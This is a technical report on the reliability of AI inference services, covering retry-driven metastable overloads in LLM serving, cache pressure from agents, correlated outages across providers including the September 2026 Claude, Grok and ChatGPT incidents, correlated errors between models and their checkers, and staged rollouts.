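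Suppose a GPU has room for 100,000 tokens and accepts 20 requests with prompts of 3,000 tokens each. The prompts fill 60 percent of that space, but if every answer runs to 2,500 tokens, the requests will need 110,000 tokens in total. The engine then has to move some requests to slower memory or stop and restart them, which adds work when it is already busiest. People who run open models on their own machines also run into this limit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied 705 failures reported by such users and found 54 crashes from full GPU memory and seven from a KV cache that was too small.

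A developer cannot easily predict how much memory a request will take, because requests vary so much in length. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,108 calls by AI agents doing programming tasks. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens and a tenth of the prompts had more than 77,000, while the median answer had only 160. About 98 percent of the tokens in a prompt had already appeared in the agent's previous call. If the engine still has those tokens in its cache, it can skip nearly all of prefill.

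Autoscaling takes minutes to add a copy of a large model, but Zhang and Wang caused a lasting collapse with a 107-second surge. A service has to absorb a surge that short with capacity already running, or refuse some of the work.

### How a short surge becomes a long outage

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has passed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave a common framework for these failures, which engineers had called retry storms, death spirals and several other names. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since researchers in control engineering and operations research had long known about the problem.

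Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, give a small example from Amazon Web Services. Their simulated server can process 10 requests per second and receives 5, so it is only half busy. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. Each client gives up after five seconds and may retry five times. The failure then develops as follows:

1. **Trigger.** Arrivals rise to 15 per second for ten minutes. The queue grows by at least five requests per second and is full within about 30 seconds.
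2. **Timeouts.** A request at the back of a full queue has to wait 15 seconds, but its client leaves after five. The server still processes the request, and nobody receives the answer.
3. **Retries.** Clients send their requests again. Five new requests per second can turn into as many as 30 attempts.
4. **Sustained overload.** The surge ends and users again make five new requests per second. The retries alone keep the queue full, so most answers still come too late and cause further retries.
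5. **Recovery.** Operators refuse enough traffic for the queue to drain, or restart the server to empty it. Once answers arrive in time, the retries stop and the server can accept its normal load again.

In the simulation, the server was still stuck 30 minutes after the surge. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which queues stay full and the system does almost no useful work long after the cause has gone.

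Isaacs and colleagues then cut the queue limit from 150 to 35, and the server recovered by itself. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is less than the timeout, so the server finishes the requests it accepts while their clients are still waiting. The server turned away more requests during the surge, but its speed and its normal utilisation of 50 percent were unchanged.

A developer can also ask how low utilisation would have to be to rule out this failure altogether. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove that a system always recovers if its normal load is below this threshold:

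safe load = normal capacity / greatest possible amplification

Amplification is the factor by which a feedback loop can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. If retries are the only loop and a client may send each request six times, as in the Amazon example, the safe load is 17 percent of capacity. With two retries it is 33 percent. Limiting retries to 10 percent of first attempts can greatly reduce the need for idle machines, because it raises the safe load to 91 percent, provided that refusing the other retries uses almost no capacity.

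The threshold is a guarantee for the worst case, and a system above it may still survive most surges. Huang and colleagues call such a system vulnerable and note that operators choose this state because it is efficient. In their example, a database can answer 300 requests per second. A cache that answers 90 percent of requests lets the service handle 3,000, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Few developers would give up a tenfold saving in database capacity to avoid that risk. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and in other cases requires heavy overprovisioning. By his standard, even a service that receives 750 requests per second and has capacity for 1,000 can be vulnerable.

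Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 failures that were or plausibly could have been metastable, then added one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were of this kind. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45 percent of them and load spikes about 35 percent, and many had several triggers. The outages commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, so these figures show that metastable failures can be serious, but not how often a vulnerable system collapses.

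### What happened when researchers overloaded a language model

Zhang and Wang tested this mechanism on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. Calls normally arrived at 60 percent of capacity. For 107 seconds the rate rose to 2.7 times capacity, then returned to 60 percent for 12 minutes. Each client gave up after 120 seconds and could retry three times.

The surge left a backlog that would take the GPU about 182 seconds to clear, so calls at the back of the queue would time out. Service recovered within eight to nine minutes when clients did not retry, but when they did, the engine delivered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. Clients attempted every call four times, which raised normal demand from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity.

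Stopping work on a call as soon as its client disconnected helped when clients did not retry. With retries, service still failed to recover on any of the three models tested, and only 13 to 38 percent of the calls that arrived after the surge got an answer. In the detailed traces, a retry typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its own deadline. The engine started processing the prompt, then discarded the work when the client disconnected. Between 79 and 85 percent of the prompt tokens it computed belonged to calls that it later abandoned.

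The engine's own count of prompt tokens missed a third to a half of this work, because the engine counts a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears. An autoscaler that relied on this count would have underestimated the load when it needed to add capacity.

Several other controls did restore service. The table gives the results for the seven-billion-parameter model. "Answered" means answered within 14 minutes of arrival. The controls come from separate experiments with the same kind of surge, so small differences between their results mean little.

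| Control | Did service recover? | Calls from the surge that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retries limited to 10 percent of first attempts | Yes | 51–54% |
| Engine queue limited to 100 calls | Yes | 41% |
| Newest calls first, with a limit on calls sent to the engine | Yes | 93–94% |
| Retries joined to the work already in progress | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |

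The best choice depends on the user. Someone in a live chat may prefer a quick refusal to an answer ten minutes later, but an agent halfway through a long task may be unable to continue without one. A service can join a retry to its original call only if it keeps working for a while after the client disconnects. When Zhang and Wang cancelled abandoned work immediately, retries had nothing to join and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this.

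These results come from one type of GPU, artificial prompts and clients with identical deadlines. They also depend on the size of the surge. When the surge was 1.5 times capacity, it left a backlog of only 54 seconds, and all three models recovered despite retries. If clients waited ten minutes, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes before the same loop could start.

Lu and colleagues found a different feedback loop that doesn't need retries. AI agents alternate between calling the model and using tools, and an agent's later calls take little computation only while its conversation stays in the cache. A surge adds more conversations than the cache can hold, so the engine discards some and has to reprocess them from the beginning. That slows every call and keeps agents active for longer, so conversations accumulate as new agents arrive.

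In one experiment on two H100 GPUs, agents began new sessions at a steady 3.3 per minute. The engine was using only a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and the usual measures of load suggested plenty of spare capacity. Doubling the arrival rate for ten minutes then cut useful completed sessions over the next hour from 138 per hour to 17. The median delay before the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. With a smaller surge of 33 percent, the service recovered within 20 minutes.

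A second experiment confirmed the cause. When the researchers ended all the sessions that a burst of short tasks had added, service recovered within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish on their own, the number of active sessions kept growing even after the last of the added sessions had finished.

Buying more memory helps but does not remove the problem. In simulations of a larger system, the service could survive a doubling of arrivals from a starting load of up to 9 sessions per minute. Expanding the cache to 40 times the size of the GPU's own raised that limit to 19.5. Recovery could also require a drastic cut in arrivals. One simulated system had been running at half its maximum load before a surge quadrupled arrivals. It recovered when the researchers cut arrivals to a tenth of the maximum, but not when they cut them to a fifth.

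Such a large surge may be rare. In two Alibaba traffic records, which Lu and colleagues scaled down to the size of a single deployment, traffic in the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16 and 49 percent. But in the simulations, surges of 25 to 50 percent were enough when the service was already close to its maximum. A lean service may therefore run safely at half load and become fragile at 90 percent, although users notice little difference on a normal day.

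### Refusing work on purpose

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the service can complete the rest. Huang and colleagues found that operators used it in more than half of the metastable failures they studied. Reducing load below capacity isn't always enough, because retries or lost cache contents still add work. Operators who don't understand this feedback loop may not know how far to cut load, which helps explain why these outages last for hours.

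High Scalability's *Case Study Pokémon GO on Google Cloud Load Balancing* shows why adding capacity may not fix an overload. Google added more of the load-balancing machines that passed players' requests to Niantic, the game's developer. The bottleneck then moved to Niantic's servers, which were still timing out while players' phones all retried at the same time. Google then limited the traffic it passed on, which allowed Niantic to restore normal service and add capacity of its own.

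Niantic later changed the app so that each phone waited longer after every failed attempt, up to a limit, plus a random delay called jitter. *FailureAtlas* (2026) recommends the same for AI agents. In its stress test, 100 agents lost their model provider at the same moment and all retried exactly one second later. Jitter spreads such a spike over time, but it doesn't reduce the total number of retries. Zhang and Wang's clients waited a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before retrying, and the service still collapsed. A service therefore also needs a limit on retries or on the length of its queue.

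A rate limit restricts how many requests or tokens one customer can send in a given period. It works before an overload begins and stops one customer from filling the queue for everyone. For language models, limiting requests alone is crude, because one request can need hundreds of times as much work as another. In one Microsoft case, bursts of traffic and requests with unusually demanding settings overwhelmed image and reasoning models. Ranganathan and colleagues responded by limiting both the requests and the tokens that could wait in the queue, as well as each client's usage, and availability then stabilised.

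Rate limits let a developer operate with less spare capacity, but a business that depends on the model must then either accept having some requests refused at busy times or pay for a second provider. Rate limits may be sensible for a free chatbot, while a hospital or an emergency service might be willing to pay for reserved capacity instead.

### How often does a shortage of capacity cause the trouble?

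Some of the best evidence from inside a large provider comes from Ranganathan and colleagues, who examined all 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's inference service from April to June 2025. Five engineers used written rules to sort the incidents into four categories, each labelling about 31. When they labelled a sample of 31 again, about 90 percent of the labels agreed.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
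|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure, such as faulty machines | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% |
| Operations, such as rollouts and missing alerts | 6 | 4% |

About 40 percent of the engine failures were timeouts and 29 percent were exhausted resources, or about 24 and 17 percent of all incidents. Not all of these failures came from a shortage of GPUs. Some timeouts happened because the service's front end stopped waiting for a long request that the machines behind it later completed. Just before the study period, Microsoft changed how it kept connections alive, partly by sending answers as the model produced them, and one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72 to 0.47 percent of requests between February and March.

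The remedies also suggest that extra machines would not have fixed most incidents. For each incident, the engineers recorded the first action that worked:

| Action | Incidents |
|---|---|
| None, or monitoring only | 75 |
| Urgent change to code or configuration | 44 |
| More capacity | 15 |
| Restarting or rebalancing machines | 14 |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 |

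Adding capacity was the remedy in only about 10 percent of incidents, and nearly half passed without repair. Spare capacity still made some of the other remedies possible, such as moving work off broken machines. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend holding buffer GPUs for this "where feasible", and forecasting token growth so that engineers don't have to find machines during an emergency.

The study covers one company and only three months, and it leaves out less severe incidents. When an incident had several causes, the engineers counted only the one that came earliest in its summary, so the counts can miss a shortage that made another fault worse. The data are from mid-2025, so they cannot show how scarce GPUs were in 2026. The study also counts only incidents that happened, so it cannot show how many Microsoft's existing reserve had prevented.

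## When does a backup fail together with the system it protects?

A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the system it protects. Suppose a business buys access to two AI providers, each down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from events that stop both, which engineers call common-cause failures, both are down together for about 4.6 hours a year, roughly 21 times as long.

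### The beta-factor model

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced this way of calculating common-cause failures in the 1970s. Let Q be the share of time that one component is down, and let β (beta) be the share of that downtime that comes from shared causes. For two similar components:

time both are down = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the shared downtime. The second is the time when two separate failures overlap by chance. The table shows the result for two providers with 99.5 percent availability.

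| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Time both are down per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 20% | 8.9 hours |
| 100% | 43.8 hours |

Shared failures cause more joint downtime than coincidental overlaps once β passes only about half a percent. Beyond that point, more copies add little. With β at 10 percent, adding a third provider that shares the same common causes would cut downtime by about 11 minutes a year, while halving β would cut it by more than two hours.

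The model also supports buying the second provider. Even if the two providers share a tenth of their failures, adding the second cuts the time without any service from 44 hours to 4.6, so a business that rejects a backup because it isn't fully independent gives up most of the available benefit.

β is hard to estimate. Suppose one provider had 20 outages last year and the other was also down during two of them. The natural estimate of β is 10 percent, but with so few outages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. That range corresponds to both providers being down at the same time for about 45 minutes to 14 hours a year.

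### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A shared power supply is an obvious common cause of failure. Knight and Leveson (1986) found a less obvious one in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side and taking a majority vote, hoping that the programs would fail on different inputs.

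Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

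Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with roughly 130 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students hadn't copied from each other. They had stumbled over the same difficult parts of the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already described the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let d be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is:

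mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

If every input is equally hard, the variance in difficulty is zero and the programs fail independently. If programs instead fail on 10 percent of attempts at the hardest tenth of inputs and never fail on the rest, each program fails 1 percent of the time overall. Two programs then both fail on 0.1 percent of inputs, ten times the rate for independent failures.

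The experiment shows that keeping two teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent. It used students and a single task, so its numbers don't transfer to commercial software. Voting can still help, because a program that fails on an input can be outvoted if most of the others handle that input correctly.

The same equation applies to outages if hours replace inputs. Suppose two providers fail only during the busiest quarter of the week, because that is when load is high and engineers make changes. The time both are down then rises from 13 minutes a year to 53, although they share no equipment or software.

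### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users within a few hours of each other. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports still call xAI. The timeline below combines the companies' status pages with OpenAI's statement to the press.

| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic begins to report errors |
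| 6:30 | SpaceXAI reports the start of the Grok outage |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins |
| 8:17 | OpenAI has a fix in place |
| 8:25 | Anthropic says only two models still have raised error rates |
| 9:16 | The effect on Claude ends |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI marks its incident as resolved |

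Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists the affected services. Anthropic had errors on Claude's website, on its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call the models) and in its tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork. SpaceXAI had trouble with its APIs in the eastern and western United States, its website, its mobile apps and Grok on the social network X. OpenAI had problems with ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

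None of these failures was all-or-nothing. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's updates, which listed seven affected models, most of which had recovered by 8:25. OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, but the company's status entry ran from 7:58 to 9:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Xinhua describes a second period of raised error rates after the first fix.

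SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to "impacted compute partners", without naming them. It did not give the cause of the outage, though Musk promised corrective action, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic called its own problem an infrastructure issue and declined to comment to WIRED. OpenAI told the magazine that a routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users.

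**Did the failure in Memphis take down Claude?** It is plausible that live Claude traffic ran there. SpaceXAI didn't say which of two Memphis sites had failed, but Anthropic was a customer of both. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of the first, a SpaceXAI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the second, much larger site serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes the announcement of the May deal, in which Anthropic planned to use the first site to improve capacity for paying Claude subscribers.

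The timing fits too, since the two services failed within minutes of each other. Anthropic's first report came seven minutes before SpaceXAI's stated start, but a status page mostly records when staff noticed a problem, so the gap is weak evidence of which failed first. The explanation is still an inference, because Anthropic has many other suppliers and an "infrastructure issue" could have been in any of them or in its own software.

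The lease gave Anthropic a large amount of computing capacity at a time when users were complaining about limits. But if Memphis was the cause, the lease also put Claude and Grok in the same failure domain, a set of components that one event can disable together. A customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have had no reason to notice this.

No public evidence supports a common cause for the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages. Journalists first suspected a cloud or network supplier, but Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare reported no major outage. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* concludes that the evidence fits several overlapping outages better than a single common one. There were also complaints about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* treats that case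 as less firmly established because Google had not acknowledged an incident.

Some people on X suggested that ChatGPT was overloaded by users who switched to it when Claude and Grok failed. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* repeats this as speculation. The timing fits, because OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the other two outages. But OpenAI blamed routing and didn't mention a surge. A sudden rise in traffic can expose a routing fault, so both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI would have to release its traffic data for 6:30 to 7:43 to settle the question.

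Counts of user complaints don't help much, because they differ widely between trackers. Downdetector, which collects them, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT, its highest count for the service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Pulsetic's count for the same incident peaked at 11 an hour, and its count for Claude was much higher, at 185.

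International Business Times noted that, a day after the outages, none of the companies had published a detailed account of the causes. OpenAI has since marked its incident page "Write-up published". On 21 September Claude failed again while complaints about Grok rose, and users again suspected a shared SpaceXAI data centre. Hindustan Times' *Claude down update* reports that Anthropic had identified the cause but had not disclosed it.

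Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge how likely such an overlap is to recur unless they know what caused it. In the beta-factor model, this means they have to choose a backup without knowing β. A provider has legitimate reasons, including security, to keep its suppliers and data-centre layout confidential, but it could still tell customers which other AI services depend on the same sites.

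### How often outages overlap

The first systematic study of these outages is *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* by Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025). They collected incident records for eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and examined how long failures lasted, when they happened and which services failed together. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Failures at both companies followed strong weekly and monthly patterns. OpenAI was better at keeping a failure in one of its services from reaching the others.

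If two providers tend to have their bad hours at the same times of the week, their outages will overlap more than the simple calculation predicts. The findings on isolation are relevant to anyone who plans to switch between two services from the same company. The study predates the data-centre deals of 2026, so it cannot show whether leasing has made outages at different companies overlap more.

A newer count suggests that incidents at different providers often overlap by chance. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) adds up incidents from official status pages. That month, Anthropic reported 24 incidents lasting 88.8 hours in total, and OpenAI reported 14 lasting 44.8 hours. If each company's own incidents did not overlap, Anthropic had an open incident for about 12 percent of the month and OpenAI for about 6 percent. Independent incidents with those totals would coincide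 for about five hours, in roughly three episodes. Incidents at both companies on the same morning are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence of a shared cause.

After the September outages, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* cited the companies' own availability figures for the previous 90 days, which were 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than three minutes over the whole period. OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes and fell entirely within Anthropic's incident on 3 September, so that overlap alone was about 12 times the expected total.

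The two calculations disagree mainly because they count different things. Most of the incidents in IsDown's list were minor. An incident can stay open for hours while only some models or requests fail, and an availability percentage can count it as much less than full downtime. The figures also come from different months. A business can measure its own risk by recording its failed requests and counting the minutes when both providers were failing on the tasks it needs.

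### What each kind of backup still shares

Failover means moving work from a failed component to a backup. Its value depends on what the two share, and the most independent backups tend to be the hardest to use.

| Backup | What it may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another region | Settings, login system, software release, model | Spare capacity and traffic-switching software |
| Another type of chip | Model, prompts, routing, sometimes the building | Separate serving code and tests |
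| Same model in another cloud | Model faults, some of the developer's software | A second contract and integration |
| Another provider's model | Network suppliers, leased data centres, surges of users | Separate prompts, tools and tests |
| No AI model | Very little | Slower or poorer results |

**A backup in another region** protects against a local loss of power or network. On 23 July 2026, network maintenance by an OpenAI supplier went wrong and disrupted traffic into and out of one region, causing errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API (OpenAI, 2026). Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption. Full recovery came almost seven hours after the outage began. The safeguard prolonged the outage, which is consistent with Sagan's warning about redundancy.

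A second region gives less protection against mistakes that engineers deploy to every region. In another incident, OpenAI made a configuration change that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. The service could no longer fetch essential user data, and logins, conversations and image generation failed intermittently across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. A standby region with the same configuration and software would have had the same fault.

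A backup model from the same company can also fail together with the model it is meant to replace. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued actions at once. According to OpenAI (2026), this reduced capacity for several models for about 30 minutes. Anyone using one of those models as a backup for another would have had less protection than expected.

Regional backups can justify building less redundancy into individual data centres. Meta (2025) describes accepting a single point of failure in some new data centres because it needed capacity quickly and full redundancy would have taken longer. An excavator later damaged a power pole, and Meta had to cut the power to a data centre. The company argues for handling such losses in the software that assigns work to machines. This is a reasonable way to save money if the software can move the work to other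 sites and those sites keep enough capacity free to take it.

Running the backup on a different type of chip protects against a defect or shortage that affects one manufacturer. Both copies still use the same weights, and often the same prompts and routing software, so a fault in any of these can affect both. Engineers also have to write and test serving code for each chip, and rounding differences between chips can change some answers. Using several types of chip can make faults harder to trace, as Anthropic found in 2025 when bugs produced different symptoms on different types.

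**Running the same model in another cloud** avoids many of the problems of switching models. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude, for example, so a customer can keep most of its prompts and tests. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests this option for businesses that worry that a substitute model would give different outputs. However, a fault in the model itself would affect both copies. The customer also has to find out whether the second cloud runs the model on its own machines with its own login system, or depends on the developer for either.

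**A backup model from another provider** removes the most shared causes of failure, but some remain. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 cut off ChatGPT and many unrelated websites because they all relied on Cloudflare to carry their traffic. Leased data centres can also give rivals a shared point of failure. Cursor, which offers models from several providers, also failed on 3 September and blamed simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) makes the same point about businesses that use several providers as a fallback.

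Customers can also create a common cause of failure by all choosing the same backup. A provider that runs at 80 percent utilisation can accept 25 percent more work. If a rival with the same workload fails and all its customers switch to this provider, it has room for only a quarter of their work. The rest will be refused or delayed, even though nothing at the backup provider has broken.

When AI agents switch to a backup provider, they add more load than the number of requests suggests, because the backup has none of their conversations in its cache. Based on the share of repeated tokens that Lu and colleagues measured, the first call after a switch can require the backup to process about 50 times as many uncached tokens as the original provider would have.

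Even if the backup model is available, it must also be able to do the first model's job. Prompts tuned for one model can work worse on another. The second model may also choose different tools, fill in their inputs differently or return an answer in a form that the next program cannot read. Thoughtworks warns that a business needs a set of tests for every model it might use, and that automatic switching adds complexity. The business must repeat those tests whenever either provider changes its model.

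A somewhat worse backup can still be a good one. If the usual model completes 95 percent of tasks and the backup completes 90 percent, a business that switches during an outage keeps about 95 percent of its normal output. Switching makes sense for drafting emails or sorting support requests, where people can correct the extra mistakes. An agent that sends payments or deletes files may do better to stop and wait.

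The switch to the second provider also has to work. In the example with two providers and β at 10 percent, suppose the switch fails one time in ten because of an expired password or an outdated prompt. The business then loses about 8.5 hours a year instead of 4.6. Sending a small share of real work to the second provider all year is an inexpensive way to find such faults.

**A fallback without an AI model** is often the most independent choice. Thoughtworks describes a search feature that returns to keyword matching when the model is unavailable and tells users that the advanced version is offline. Many internal tools don't need even this. If a summary can wait until the afternoon, 44 hours of downtime a year may cost less than a second contract and set of tests.

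### When one model checks another

Developers also use redundancy to catch bad answers. A second model may grade the first model's work, review its code or look for harmful requests. This check can fail even when both models are running normally, because they can make the same mistake.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task in which models screened résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

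Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers and architectures. Buying a checker from a different provider could therefore reduce shared errors, but the strongest available checker may still share more of the first model's mistakes than a weaker one would.

Kim and colleagues also studied models that judge other models. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the answer as correct, so correlated errors inflate the scores of models that resemble the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reaches a similar result with a different measure, which adjusts for agreement that arises simply because both models are accurate. Judges still gave higher scores to models similar to themselves,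 and more capable models made more similar mistakes.

The 60 percent figure needs care for two reasons. First, it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time both fail and still rarely fail together. Second, some questions have wrong answer keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5 percent of the questions in one widely used test contain errors. If two accurate models both give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, the researchers will count this as an identical mistake. The effect grows as models improve, because faulty questions make up more of their remaining "errors". It could explain part of the correlation among the best models, though probably not the judges' preference for similar models on open-ended work.

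Eckhardt and Lee's equation suggests why separately built models might fail together. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and developers train on much of the same public text. If a misconception is widespread in that text, models from every company can learn it.

The value of a second safeguard depends on what share of the first one's misses it catches. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of harmful requests get past both. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 5 percent do. The second filter still helps, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of five.

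Shared errors can change which checker a team should choose. For example, one checker might catch 80 percent of errors in general but only 40 percent of the main model's errors, because the two models are similar. Another might catch 60 percent of both. The second checker is the better backup despite its lower test score, because it catches more of the main model's errors. To find this out, the team has to run the main model and each checker on the same cases and look at which errors get through.

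Average miss rates are also less reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm, because an attacker can keep looking for the cases that both layers miss, while ordinary users send a mixture of easy and hard ones. A safeguard that doesn't depend on a model recognising a bad request may then add more protection than another model would. Examples include limits on who can use a capability, a cap on how much one account can do, and human review of the most serious actions.

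Every extra layer also has drawbacks even when nothing fails. A checking model, for example, uses computing capacity and delays the answer. If two filters each block 1 percent of harmless requests, together they may block almost 2 percent, or fewer if their mistakes overlap. For low-risk uses, a developer may reasonably keep one well-tested filter and use the freed capacity to answer faster.

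## What can a staged rollout detect, and what does it miss?

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty change, because only a few people receive the change before somebody has time to notice the fault. The expected harm is roughly:

harm ≈ number of users × share exposed × time to detection and rollback × harm per user per hour

If a fault takes an hour to find and remove, exposing 1 percent of users to it instead of all of them cuts the harm by 99 percent. This assumes the team finds the fault equally fast in both cases, but evidence accumulates more slowly in a small canary release.

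Suppose the service handles R requests an hour, the fault spoils a share p of them, and the canary receives a share s. The team acts after seeing k failures and then takes D hours to roll back. The canary produces s × p × R failures an hour, so the first k failures take k / (s × p × R) hours to appear. By the end of the rollback:

total failures = k + s × p × R × D

A smaller canary reduces only the second term. The table assumes a million requests an hour, a team that acts after 100 failures and a rollback that takes one hour.

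| Share of requests the fault spoils | Who gets the change | Time until 100 failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Everyone | Under 1 second | 500,100 |
| Half | 1% of users | 72 seconds | 5,100 |
| One in 10,000 | Everyone | 1 hour | 200 |
| One in 10,000 | 1% of users | 100 hours | 101 |

The canary prevents almost half a million failures from the obvious fault. It prevents only 99 from the rare one, while delaying the change for everyone else by about four days.

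### Two changes that reached everyone

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it released new rules for spotting attacks, and computers that loaded them crashed. The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to one in a hundred of those machines and withdrawn them after the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. Withdrawing the rules protected machines that had not yet received them, but it did not repair those already stuck in a loop of crashes and restarts. It took ten days for about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows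 machines to be back online.

CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its program, releasing them first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released detection rules after automatic checks but without stages, because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through the checks. The program supplied 20 values to a new type of rule, but the type's definition listed 21. The tests and the first four released rules all accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read that position. One of the July rules required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The tool that checked the rules before release was also designed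 for 21 values.

CrowdStrike says it trusted the July rules partly because four earlier releases had succeeded. Four successes are weak evidence, and these were even weaker because none of the releases used the faulty part.

CrowdStrike then began releasing new rules to a canary first and then to increasingly large groups, waiting after each step to collect data. Customers can now decide when and where to accept them. The company also began testing every new rule before release, and it changed the program to check the length of its list before reading from it.

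The Cloudflare outage that cut off ChatGPT on 18 November 2025 followed a similar pattern. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a data file for a machine-learning model used to distinguish bots from people. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it could handle up to 200. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries, which pushed the file over the limit and crashed the software. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems copied each new version to every machine in the network.

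An automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers began to see errors, but engineers needed almost three more hours to find the cause and stop the bad files. A staged release with automatic rollback can avoid most of that delay, because it can restore the old file before anyone knows what is wrong with the new one. The recovery also caused a smaller failure, in which a backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for almost an hour.

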